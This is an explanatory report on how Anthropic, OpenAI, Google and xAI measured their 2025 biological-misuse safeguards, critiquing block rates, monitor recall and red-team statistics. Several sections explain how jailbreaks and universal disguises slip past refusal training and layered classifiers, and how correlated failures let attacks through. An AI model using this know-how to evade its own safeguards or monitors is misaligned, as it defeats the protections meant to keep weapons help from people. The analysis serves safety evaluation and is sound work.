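# Reported effectiveness of biological-misuse safeguards in the 2025 frontier AI launches

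## The 2025 launches and the safeguards they activated

Biological-misuse safeguards, which keep people from using an AI model to make a biological weapon, became a prominent part of product launches in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI build large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Between May and August, each company released a model with strong knowledge of biology and put extra protections around it. Some also published figures on what share of harmful requests the protections stopped, what hired attackers extracted, and how long a repair took.

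### Why biology, and why novices

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, explained in July 2025 that biological weapons depend less on rare materials than nuclear weapons do, so security rests more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He said an unguarded version of OpenAI's new model could narrow the knowledge gap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). The concern is therefore mainly about novices, who have the most to gain from expert help on demand. Developers call this gain uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it.

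Three of the companies already had rules on biological misuse before the launches. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards before the release of a model that reaches its High capability level. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied that product, defines this level for biology as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) uses a similar definition, but refers to a "low-resourced actor" instead of a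 novice and specifies a mass-casualty event as the harm.

It is still unclear how large the danger is. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) called it "uncertain and not yet empirically established". OpenAI had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spend three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent without safeguards. They saw substantial potential for uplift, chiefly for graduate students and researchers with some laboratory experience. The model made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. A beginner would also still need practical skill and judgement, but the experts worried about novices who were resourceful and persistent.

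### An attacker who needs weeks of help

The safeguards are aimed mainly at this persistent novice. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a wider group of experts at a meeting of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They described work that requires a lot of knowledge and skill, fails easily and often has a bottleneck step. Anthropic concluded from this that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months.

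OpenAI arrived at nearly the same place by a more elaborate route. With outside experts it mapped the stages through which an attacker would have to pass, and marked some steps as critical. A step counts as critical if failure there stops an attacker or costs a great deal of time, if it recurs across different types of attacker, and if AI plays a central part in getting past it. The map indicated that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently over weeks or months. Google DeepMind likewise assumed many interactions over an extended period, and added that each one gives its safeguards another chance to detect the attempt. (The agreement is worth a little less than it looks, since SecureBio advised both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

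How reliable a safeguard must be depends on how many good answers an attacker needs. If one were enough, the safeguard would have to stop almost every attempt, but if the attacker needs dozens, it can fail occasionally and still prevent the project from succeeding, provided that the failures don't come from a method the attacker can use repeatedly.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all harmful questions in a domain. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. When Anthropic proposed a way to rate their severity, it noted that developers and governments had no agreed framework for doing so.

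*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic's safeguards researchers, explains why universal jailbreaks matter most. To help a novice, a model's answers must be reliable, because novices usually cannot check scientific claims. The answers must also cover the vast majority of the questions on which the novice is stuck, and they must be specific, since general knowledge is available elsewhere. A universal jailbreak meets all these requirements at once and in effect removes the model's safeguards.

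Sharma and colleagues also offered a toy calculation as an illustration. It treats the project as a chain of *N* steps and assumes that at each step the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of a detailed answer at every step is 0.6 to the power *N*, or about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. The model could break down because a patient attacker can ask again after a failure, and a jailbreak that works at one step probably makes success at the next more likely.

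Both companies designed their protections around this reasoning. OpenAI described preventing universal jailbreaks as the core of its work. Anthropic stated in its launch announcement that the ASL-3 measures are not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also provisionally excluded from its main analysis an attacker who gets a usable plan in one short session.

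### Refusals, classifiers and the unguarded model

The oldest safeguard is training the model itself to refuse harmful requests. This was weak on its own. Anthropic acknowledged in its safeguards report that many publicly known universal jailbreaks could get round the refusals of most models of the time. The 2025 launches mainly added classifiers as a second line of defence. A classifier is a separate model, or a probe on the main model's internal activity, that scores inputs or outputs and blocks those it rates as harmful.

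Anthropic's version starts from a written list, called a constitution, of the kinds of content to permit and to restrict. A language model generates many sample questions and answers in each category. The developers then vary the samples, for instance by translating and paraphrasing them, and train the classifiers on the result. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it. The second classifier updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off if the score passes a set limit. Developers can cover a new kind of threat by changing the list and retraining the classifiers. At the launch of Claude Opus 4, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

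OpenAI's system has two stages. A fast classifier flags material about biology, and a slower reasoning model then assigns that material a risk category and determines whether the user may see it. The categories range from weapons work with no likely legitimate use to general scientific explanation. The hard decisions involve dual-use biology, which falls between these extremes and covers research that could be used for a vaccine or a weapon.

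Classifiers miss some harmful items and wrongly block some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier blocks. A stricter setting usually increases both recall and wrongful blocks, so recall is not very informative without precision or the false positive rate.

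The companies back up their classifiers with slower measures. They scan past conversations for misuse, ban accounts and patch newly discovered weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting universal jailbreaks, and arranged for vetted researchers to work with looser restrictions. Developers test the layers together through red teaming, in which people or programs attack the system. This usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test set that obtain a harmful answer.

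A safeguarded model may write a page on a forbidden subject that is vague or omits the parts that matter. To judge whether such an answer is harmful, developers compare it with the answer from a helpful-only model, a version of the same model without refusal training.

### Grading an answer by its detail

Sharma and colleagues turned the comparison into a score, and Anthropic used the same approach in its launch tests. The method, rubric grading, works as follows:

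1. A helpful-only model answers each forbidden question several times.
2. The details that recur in those answers become a checklist, or rubric, for that question.
3. A language model compares the answer under test with the checklist and awards points for the details present, even where the answer is in another language.
4. The total, the rubric score, is set against the average score of the helpful-only answers.

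Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme counted an answer as a successful jailbreak if it contained at least half as many of the expected details as a helpful-only model's answers did on average. If that model's answers to a question averaged eight expected details, an answer with four would be a successful jailbreak, while one with three would count as a success for the safeguard.

The pass mark is a convention and varies between tests. In a later set of automated tests in the same study, an answer passed if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in the helpful-only answers, including at least two distinct harmful topics. In a public challenge described in Anthropic's safeguards report, each of eight questions had its own fixed pass mark, ranging from about 42% to about 91% of the average helpful-only score that Anthropic published for that question. A "successful jailbreak" on one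 question could therefore be a much fuller answer than on another.

The rubric counts details, but counting them cannot establish that a novice could act on them. Sharma and colleagues conceded that their grading had trouble separating harmless knowledge from actionable information, which could produce errors in either direction. Half the details might be nearly useless if the missing half includes a step that nobody can guess, or they might be enough if a textbook supplies the rest.

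### Five launches

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3 protections, without having determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic said such evaluations take longer to resolve as models approach the threshold. It activated the protections before finishing the assessment, partly to get practice in running them, and kept the option of removing them if the model proved not to need them.

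OpenAI also activated safeguards as a precaution when it launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for users, on 17 July. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice, but it reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that several small gains could together cross it. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the precautionary wording for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5.

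Google DeepMind relied largely on expert judgement to assess Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Eight internal and seven external experts tested the model on attack scenarios and estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches at some stages. This met the company's early-warning threshold, but it remained unclear whether the model had reached the full capability level.

xAI was the exception. It presented Grok 4 in a demonstration on 9 July (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025), and a week later Fortune (2025) reported that the company had published no safety report for the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, gives the model's strong results as the reason for its biology filters. Grok 4 scored at least 60% on the text questions of a virology test on which human experts score 22.1%. xAI cautioned that such a high score shows greater capability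 but not necessarily greater risk.

| Date (2025) | Model | Trigger for the extra safeguards | Kinds of figures published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | ASL-3, as a precaution: need for it not ruled out | Block rates on fixed question sets; red-team results; rubric scores under jailbreaks; effect and speed of retraining; some wrongful blocks |
| 9 July; card dated 20 August | Grok 4 (xAI) | Strong scores on biology tests | Answer rates on harmful queries of many kinds, with and without jailbreaks; none for the biology filters |
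| 17 July | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High capability, as a precaution | Safe-answer rates; recall and precision of the monitors; red-team findings; novices' quiz scores with and without the model |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | Early-warning threshold for CBRN uplift, as a precaution | None on how well the CBRN safeguards work |
| 7 August | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | High capability, as a precaution | Safe-answer rates; refusals in an outside evaluation; monitor results carried over from ChatGPT agent |

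The last column is very uneven. The forum essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* concluded that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though not a complete safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release). It found almost no information from Google DeepMind about its safeguards, and no account from xAI of what its filters were or how good they were.

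The title of that essay reflects how the case for releasing a model changed in 2025. The case came to depend on the quality of the safeguards once a developer could no longer rule out that its model was dangerous. Safeguard quality had been secondary while the developer could argue that its model had too little knowledge to be dangerous.

In risk management, a key risk indicator is a measured signal, such as a capability score, that shows risk has risen when it crosses a threshold. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works and has a target that the safeguard must meet to keep risk tolerable. The biology tests behind the five launches served as rough risk indicators. Block rates, recall and repair times seem like natural control indicators, but they would need targets, and Anthropic wrote that a quantitative target for the robustness of its safeguards was difficult to identify.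 It instead used a largely qualitative standard, which was to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. Because nobody has yet set a numerical target, it is unclear whether the published figures can show that a control meets one.

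## Anthropic's block rates on fixed sets of harmful prompts

A block rate is the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts that a developer's system stops. Anthropic published five block rates for the classifiers it was about to launch with Claude Opus 4, ranging from 64.6% to 100%. The classifiers were the same each time, so the rates differ because the prompt sets differ.

### Building a Constitutional Classifier

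Sharma and colleagues went from the constitution, the written list that gives the classifiers their name, to a working safeguard in five steps:

1. They wrote down harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A helpful-only model wrote questions across all the categories, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed the refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces.
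3. Programs multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers trained two language models on the result, one to judge inputs and one to judge outputs, and mixed in a large pool of ordinary harmless material.
5. They chose the score at which each classifier blocks, trying to catch as many attacks as possible without stopping too many harmless requests.

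Adding examples from the harmless half of the constitution improved the classifiers' resistance to attack by over 40%. This is probably because wrongful blocks were limited. A classifier that flags school chemistry as weapons work has to be made less strict to stay within the limit, and it then lets more attacks through.

The input classifier receives everything the user has sent, inside a template that describes the task, and predicts the next words of a verdict. This resembles language models' initial training task, and it worked better than adding a separate scoring layer to the model. The input classifier also checks for attempts to bypass the output classifier.

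The output classifier has a scoring layer anyway, because it must keep pace with an answer in progress. After each token it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Training it is awkward, since the label belongs to the whole answer and the opening words of a harmful answer may be innocent. Using the current score as the prediction makes training stable. Using the highest score so far is closer to real use, where a stop is final and no calmer score later on can undo it. Sharma and colleagues moved gradually from one to the other:

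prediction = (1 − *w*) × current score + *w* × highest score so far

Here *w* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

The output classifier can stop an answer after harmful text has already reached the user. In a test on 10,000 complete answers to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%. The researchers then took the answers that only the output classifier had caught and cut each one where the stream would have ended. A language model judged 117 of these fragments harmful, or 1.17% of the attempts. Counting these along with the 3.3% that nothing blocked, the system failed on about 4.5% of the attempts in that test.

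### From 86% to 4.4%

The best-known result for these classifiers dates from early 2025, a few months before the launch of Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues tested 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With refusal training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. Both classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons, so the result is direct evidence for the method but only indirect evidence for the biology classifiers introduced in May.

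All the attempts were based on ten questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues disguised these by combining published jailbreak techniques, techniques found by Anthropic's testers, and various transformations of the text. They then threw out every attempt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, and every attempt whose rewording had changed the question's meaning. A subset of 5,681 attempts used techniques that were not in the classifiers' training examples.

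Grading followed the rubric method, with the lower pass mark of a quarter. If a helpful-only model's answers to a question covered ten topics on average, an answer needed only three to pass, whereas the bounty programme would have required five. One language model turned any disguised answer back into plain English, another counted the topics, and a final check tested whether the answer addressed the original question. A low pass mark makes it easier for an attack to count as successful, so in this respect the 4.4% is a cautious figure.

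In other respects, the test slightly favors the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on wrongful blocks. They adjusted only two numbers, using thousands of attempts, so the distortion is probably small. The subset of unfamiliar techniques was also an easier test than it sounds. The output classifier did better on it than on familiar attacks, and the researchers offered two explanations. The answers these techniques produced were not necessarily new to the output classifier, even though the techniques were new to the input classifier. The unfamiliar attacks also tended to damage the model's answers, which made the answers look more suspicious.

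One further finding bears directly on universal jailbreaks. No single transformation in the set got answers to all ten questions.

### Why the red-teamers' prompts gave a much lower baseline

The same study reports a second set of attack success rates, which initially seem very different from the first. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the prompts sent during the bounty programme on models with different amounts of protection.

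| Protection | Synthetic attempts, chemical weapons | Sampled red-team prompts, CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | Close to 100%, because of the filter | About 16% |
| Refusal training | 86% | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | Not reported | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 4.4% | 0.5% |

The unguarded model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the red-team prompts, although people had written them to get harmful answers. Its rate on the synthetic prompts was close to 100%. Most of the gap comes from filtering. A synthetic prompt stayed in the test only if it worked on a helpful-only model, while the red-team sample had no such filter and presumably contains many probes and failed attempts. Sharma and colleagues suggested that participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the safeguards, in which case even a full answer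 would score badly on the original rubric. A red-team answer also needed half the detail of a helpful-only answer to count as harmful, instead of the quarter required for synthetic prompts.

The two columns estimate different quantities, so the 4.4% and 0.5% figures don't show that the system in the right-hand column was nine times as safe. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), two attack success rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same underlying quantity, with the same kind of attack goals and the same definition of success. The system in the right-hand column was also an early prototype that blocked a great deal of harmless traffic.

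The share of successes that each layer removed was roughly the same in both tests, although their prompts and pass marks were very different. This is more useful to know than either final percentage. Refusal training removed about 14% of the successes in one test and about 12% in the other, and the classifiers then removed about 95% and 96% of what remained. Some of the similarity may be luck.

The smallest percentages are also the ones most exposed to grading errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

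expected measured rate = (share of true successes the grader recognises) × (true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − true rate)

The second term matters little when the true rate is high, but it can be much larger than the first when the true rate is very low. If a grader wrongly counted one in 200 failed attacks as successful, the measured attack success rate would be 0.5% even for a system that nobody had broken. A grader can also miss harmful answers, which makes the measured rate too low. A reported rate of 0.5% therefore shows little more than that the rate was very low on this set.

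### The launch figures of May 2025

Before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested new classifiers trained on biology. An attempt counted as blocked if a classifier stopped either the prompt or the answer.

| Collection | Jailbreak techniques applied? | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge | No | 64.6% |
| VCT, a virology troubleshooting benchmark | No | 72.3% |
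| Prompts from an internal uplift trial | None reported | 100% |
| About 10,000 variants of 25 biology questions | Yes | 99.7% |
| Attacks from earlier bug-bounty testing | Yes | 98.3% (earlier system: 93.1%) |

The two lowest block rates are for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Anthropic did not expect to block every question in either benchmark, because both deliberately leave out the most dangerous ones. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains that 122 biosecurity questions containing sensitive information were removed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), VCT covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting that could be used for good or harm, and excludes explicitly hazardous material.

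Nobody has said what percentage of WMDP questions a classifier should block, so the 64.6% block rate is hard to interpret, and a rise to 80% could be good or bad. *The WMDP Benchmark* also reports that two models scored about as well on the 122 private questions as on the public ones, both before and after training to remove hazardous knowledge. The public questions therefore seem to be a fair proxy for dangerous material when testing what a model knows. A good classifier, however, should treat the two sets differently, allowing questions that are safe to publish and blocking those that aren't. A 100% block rate on WMDP would mean that the classifiers blocked every question judged safe to release.

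The 100% figure comes from the opposite kind of collection. Anthropic described the source only as an internal uplift trial about planning an attack of concern. Its Frontier Red Team has described several such trials, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a trial with eight to ten people per group and a version of Claude with its safeguards removed.

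If the prompts behind the 100% came from a trial like that, their content was close to ideal, because they came from people working through the very task that worries Anthropic. But they did not test the classifiers against attacks, since someone using a model without safeguards has no reason to disguise a question. The figure would then show that the classifiers detect plain requests on the central subject. It may also rest on very few people. In the extreme case where each person's prompts are either all blocked or all missed, a result of no misses across ten people would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 26%, because 0.74 to the power 10 is roughly 5%.

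The bug-bounty comparison has the best design of the five. Anthropic took attacks that people had used against an early version of the classifiers and kept those that drew answers at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's. An earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of human attack without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, blocked 93.1% of them, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. Anthropic needed a comparison with a well-tested system because its production classifiers were smaller than the ones people had attacked at length and were required to block fewer harmless requests, so they could easily have been weaker.

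The link is less trustworthy if the newer classifiers had already been trained on similar attacks. In a successor study, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in classifier training. Anthropic reported no such precaution for the May comparison. It also didn't report the size of the set, so the margin of error can't be calculated.

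### Ten thousand variants of 25 questions

Anthropic's 99.7% block rate is the most impressive of the launch results. A biology expert wrote 25 questions of the kind Anthropic expected an attacker to ask. Anthropic then applied a variety of known jailbreak techniques, leaving out those that made the questions too complex for a helpful-only model to answer. This produced about 10,000 prompts, of which about 30 got through. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the answers, so the test evaluated the new classifiers and not Claude Opus 4 itself.

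If all 10,000 attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about a tenth of a percentage point either way. But there are on average 400 versions of each question, and a classifier that recognises or misses the subject in one version will probably do the same in many of the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses a similar case, a mathematics test with the same questions translated into many languages. If the scores for all versions of a question are perfectly correlated, those versions count as a single observation.

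Statisticians have a standard correction for this, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to safety tests:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *m* the number in each cluster, and *ρ* (rho) the correlation between results in the same cluster, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With *n* at 10,000 and *m* at 400, the effective sample falls to about 2,000 if the correlation is only 0.01, to about 245 if it is 0.1 (a value Kaur uses for illustration), and to 25, the number of questions, if it is 1. Anthropic did not publish the correlation, and outsiders cannot calculate it from the total.

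If a system missed 1% of attacks, a sample of 245 independent attempts would show no more than one miss about 30% of the time. A test that small can't reliably distinguish a miss rate of 0.3% from one three times as high. Kaur acknowledges that the correction is only a rule of thumb, and the usual formulas for margins of error can also be inaccurate on small or clustered sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated clustered data, and only a model that represented the clusters explicitly gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

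Sharma and colleagues had found that some questions were far easier to jailbreak than others, so the choice of 25 questions could by itself shift the result. Adding more disguised versions of each question would not fix this. Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 250 would add more information than increasing the number of versions of each from 400 to 4,000.

### Known attacks and new ones

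The techniques in the set cluster, as the questions do, and Anthropic already knew about all of them. Testing known techniques suits part of Anthropic's purpose, because the threat it ranked highest was a person who finds a working universal jailbreak by searching the internet, and that person would use known techniques. Showing that these no longer work is an achievement, since refusal training alone had not stopped many of them.

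Kaur also defends fixed test sets as a good way to rule out common failures, though they are poor at ruling out rare ones. If 1% of attempts would succeed, 520 independent prompts would all be blocked only 0.5% of the time, so a run with no failures is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. At a true rate of 0.1%, the same result would occur 59% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that failures are rarer than that.

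This arithmetic doesn't apply to kinds of attack missing from the set. Kaur points out that zero failures on one population of prompts puts no upper limit on failures in another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. People inventing new jailbreaks try to make their prompts different from those already tested. Kaur recommends that developers publish success rates for held-out families of attack alongside those for known ones. The subset of 5,681 unfamiliar attempts was a partial step toward this.

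Later findings about the classifiers support this worry. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues reported that further testing had found two classes of attack that the paired input and output classifiers were vulnerable to. They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question that prompted it. The weakness was in the system's design, and high block rates on fixed sets had not revealed it.

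### How a persistent attacker would use the remaining 0.3%

An average block rate counts every attempt equally, but an attacker can keep using whatever works. Suppose that the 25 biology questions each appeared in the same 400 disguises, and that one disguise worked on every question while the other 399 always failed. That disguise would be a universal jailbreak, but it would account for only 25 failures in 10,000 attempts. The block rate would be 99.75%, slightly better than the one Anthropic reported.

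Two systems that both block 99.7% of attempts can differ in how easily an attacker gets many answers. If the failures are pure chance, each attempt has a 0.3% probability of success, so an attacker who needs 30 answers would have to make about 10,000 attempts, any of which the developer's monitoring could detect. If a single disguise causes nearly all the failures, the attacker needs at most 400 attempts to find it and about 30 more to use it. A table of failures by technique could distinguish the two cases. Sharma and colleagues made a similar check in their earlier test by looking for a transformation that answered all ten questions, but Anthropic published only the total for the May figures.

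By chance alone, an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed than a single percentage suggests. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, *p* is 1% and *k* is 392, which gives a 98% chance of at least one success. If *p* is 0.3%, the chance passes one half after 231 attempts. Anthropic's block rates count single attempts, so they measure a different quantity from rates that count the best of many.

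Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this uneven spread of risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They generated large sets of queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and estimated how likely the model was to give a harmful answer to each query. A few queries often accounted for much of the risk, and the probability for the worst query rose in a regular way as the number of queries grew, which let the researchers extrapolate to larger sets. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that attackers don't adapt and that they draw their queries from the same source as the test, so it doesn't address new techniques. It does suggest that a fixed set would be better used to measure how likely the worst prompts are to produce a harmful answer, and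 how quickly that probability rises as the set grows.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a fixed set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges to compare classifier designs. It rates complete systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that red-teamers found per thousand queries, which counts reusable attack methods rather than individual prompts that get through. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

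## Recall and miss rates reported by OpenAI, xAI and Google

Anthropic reported block rates for its input and output classifiers as a single system, while OpenAI published a separate score for each layer of the safeguards on ChatGPT agent. The separate scores show how much each layer contributes, but the underlying tests don't support multiplying them into one overall figure. xAI published a miss rate for a biology filter four months after it presented Grok 4. Google DeepMind published no such figure for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

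### The layers around ChatGPT agent

The innermost layer is the model's own training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The model can therefore answer a dual-use question safely without refusing, by giving an explanation too general to guide laboratory work.

Two monitors then check all of the product's traffic: the fast topic classifier, which picks out text about biology, and the slower reasoning monitor, which places that text in a written taxonomy of biological threats. The most important categories are:

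- weaponization, meaning help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use
- high-risk dual-use biology, meaning help that would meaningfully enable someone to make, alter or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine
- low-risk dual-use biology, meaning general explanations that would not directly equip anyone for such work.

The reasoning monitor has to separate weaponization and high-risk material from all other biology. In each turn of a conversation, both monitors scan the user's message, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer, so they may have more than one chance to detect a harmful exchange.

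### The model without its monitors

OpenAI tested the trained model alone on two sets of prompts. The red-team set came from experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who were trying to extract weapons information or actionable dual-use help. The production set resembled ordinary traffic, but OpenAI had filtered it heavily to leave mainly dual-use and weaponization queries. Three weeks later, OpenAI reported results on the same two sets for GPT-5.

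| Model | Safe answers, red-team prompts | Safe answers, filtered production prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.779 | 0.905 |
| o3 | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| ChatGPT agent (release candidate) | 0.879 | 0.969 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.936 | 0.968 |

ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the red-team prompts. OpenAI described these as the cases in which the other safeguards are needed. The older o4-mini, which OpenAI did not class as High capability, failed on 22.1%, so the failure rate fell by almost half. OpenAI chose both sets for their difficulty, so neither shows how often unsafe answers occur in normal use.

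Compared with ChatGPT agent, gpt-5-thinking did better on the red-team prompts and slightly worse on the production prompts, where the score dropped from 0.969 to 0.957. OpenAI didn't publish the size of either set, so the differences are hard to judge. If the production set had 500 prompts, the drop would amount to six answers. The gain on the red-team prompts may be partly because testers wrote them during the ChatGPT agent campaign and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.

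### What the two monitors caught

| Monitor | Task | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Find text about biology | Sample representing production traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Find weaponization and high-risk dual-use content | Deliberately hard biology cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

The topic classifier's recall largely reflects the threshold OpenAI chose. That threshold gave a recall of at least 0.95, and OpenAI could have raised the figure by accepting more false alarms. At this setting, about a quarter of the text that the classifier passed on had nothing to do with biology. These mistakes are fairly minor, since their only consequence is that the reasoning monitor checks some harmless text.

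A more serious limitation is that the 0.960 measures recall on all biology conversations, most of which are harmless, such as students' questions about cells or patients' questions about infections. If one in 10,000 biology conversations were dangerous, the classifier could miss every dangerous one and its measured recall would hardly change. The test's labels were also synthetic, which presumably means that a model assigned them. If so, the score measures how well the classifier agrees with another model about what counts as biology.

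The reasoning monitor's test is much more relevant to dangerous use. OpenAI chose difficult examples, both successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. Biology experts labelled every example by hand and checked their labels against one another's. The monitor missed about one in six of the harmful examples, and about a third of the examples it flagged were acceptable.

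OpenAI published no breakdown of the monitor's 0.838 recall on this mixture, so the figure doesn't show which kinds of cases it missed. The monitor might have caught nearly all the jailbreaks and missed many borderline cases, where even experts can disagree about the label. Or it might have done well on the borderline cases and missed a family of jailbreaks that an attacker could use repeatedly.

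OpenAI also listed an F1 score for each monitor, 0.834 for the topic classifier and 0.730 for the reasoning monitor. F1 combines the other two numbers and adds no new measurement:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same table lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both monitors. OpenAI did not define the term, which probably refers to how consistently the monitors run. It can't be a catch rate, since the catch rates are much lower.

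For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the monitors and reprinted these scores without retesting the monitors. That is reasonable insofar as the monitors had not changed, but recall also depends on the text they read. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", answers that are as helpful as the safety policy allows, whereas earlier models were more likely to refuse outright. More of GPT-5's answers may therefore fall near the boundary that the reasoning monitor has to draw. GPT-5 was also the first model with High biological capability that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build products on a model, and this could bring in different kinds of traffic.

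### Why multiplying the scores does not work

The system stops a harmful exchange only if the topic classifier passes it on and the reasoning monitor then flags it. If these two events were independent, the monitors together would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of harmful material. This is lower than the reasoning monitor's own recall because the monitor never receives the harmful material that the classifier misses. The classifier means OpenAI doesn't have to run the slower model on everything.

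Adding the model's own training gives a figure for all three layers:

share getting through = (1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) = 0.121 × 0.196 ≈ 0.024

On this calculation, about 2.4% of difficult prompts would produce an unsafe answer that reaches the user. With gpt-5-thinking's score of 0.921, the figure would be about 1.5%. OpenAI reused the monitors' earlier scores, so the whole improvement would come from the model.

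The 2.4% figure isn't a usable estimate, even though each number in the calculation may be correct, because the numbers come from three different sets of material. The 0.121 is a failure rate on prompts written by experts, while the 0.960 comes from ordinary traffic and the 0.838 from a collection of hard cases. Nobody knows the topic classifier's recall on the experts' prompts. If it passed all of them on because they were plainly about biology, the final figure would be 2.0%. If it passed on only 70% because the others were disguised as a different subject, the figure would be 5.0%.

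Even if every layer were tested on the same prompts, multiplying their failure rates would not be justified, because the layers' failures are probably correlated. A disguise that hides a question's purpose from the model may also hide it from the monitors. Suppose that 10% of the prompts use such a disguise, that the model and the monitors each fail on 80% of those prompts, and that both do well enough on the other 90% to match the published averages. About 6.9% of all prompts would then get through, nearly three times the figure that assumes independence.

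Without an assumption about how the layers' failures are correlated, their average scores imply only that the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 12.1%. It is 0% if the monitors catch every answer that the model should have withheld, and 12.1% if they miss all of them. The upper limit depends only on the model's score, so it would be the same without the monitors.

The choice of test cases may also have biased the result, but it is unclear in which direction. An earlier monitor had missed all of the jailbreak examples, so its recall on them was zero by construction. Such examples are harder to catch than a typical sample of harmful requests, so 0.838 may understate the new monitor's recall on typical requests. But developers normally use past failures to improve the next version, and OpenAI did not report whether it had kept these examples out of the new monitor's development.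 If it had not, 0.838 may overstate recall on new attacks.

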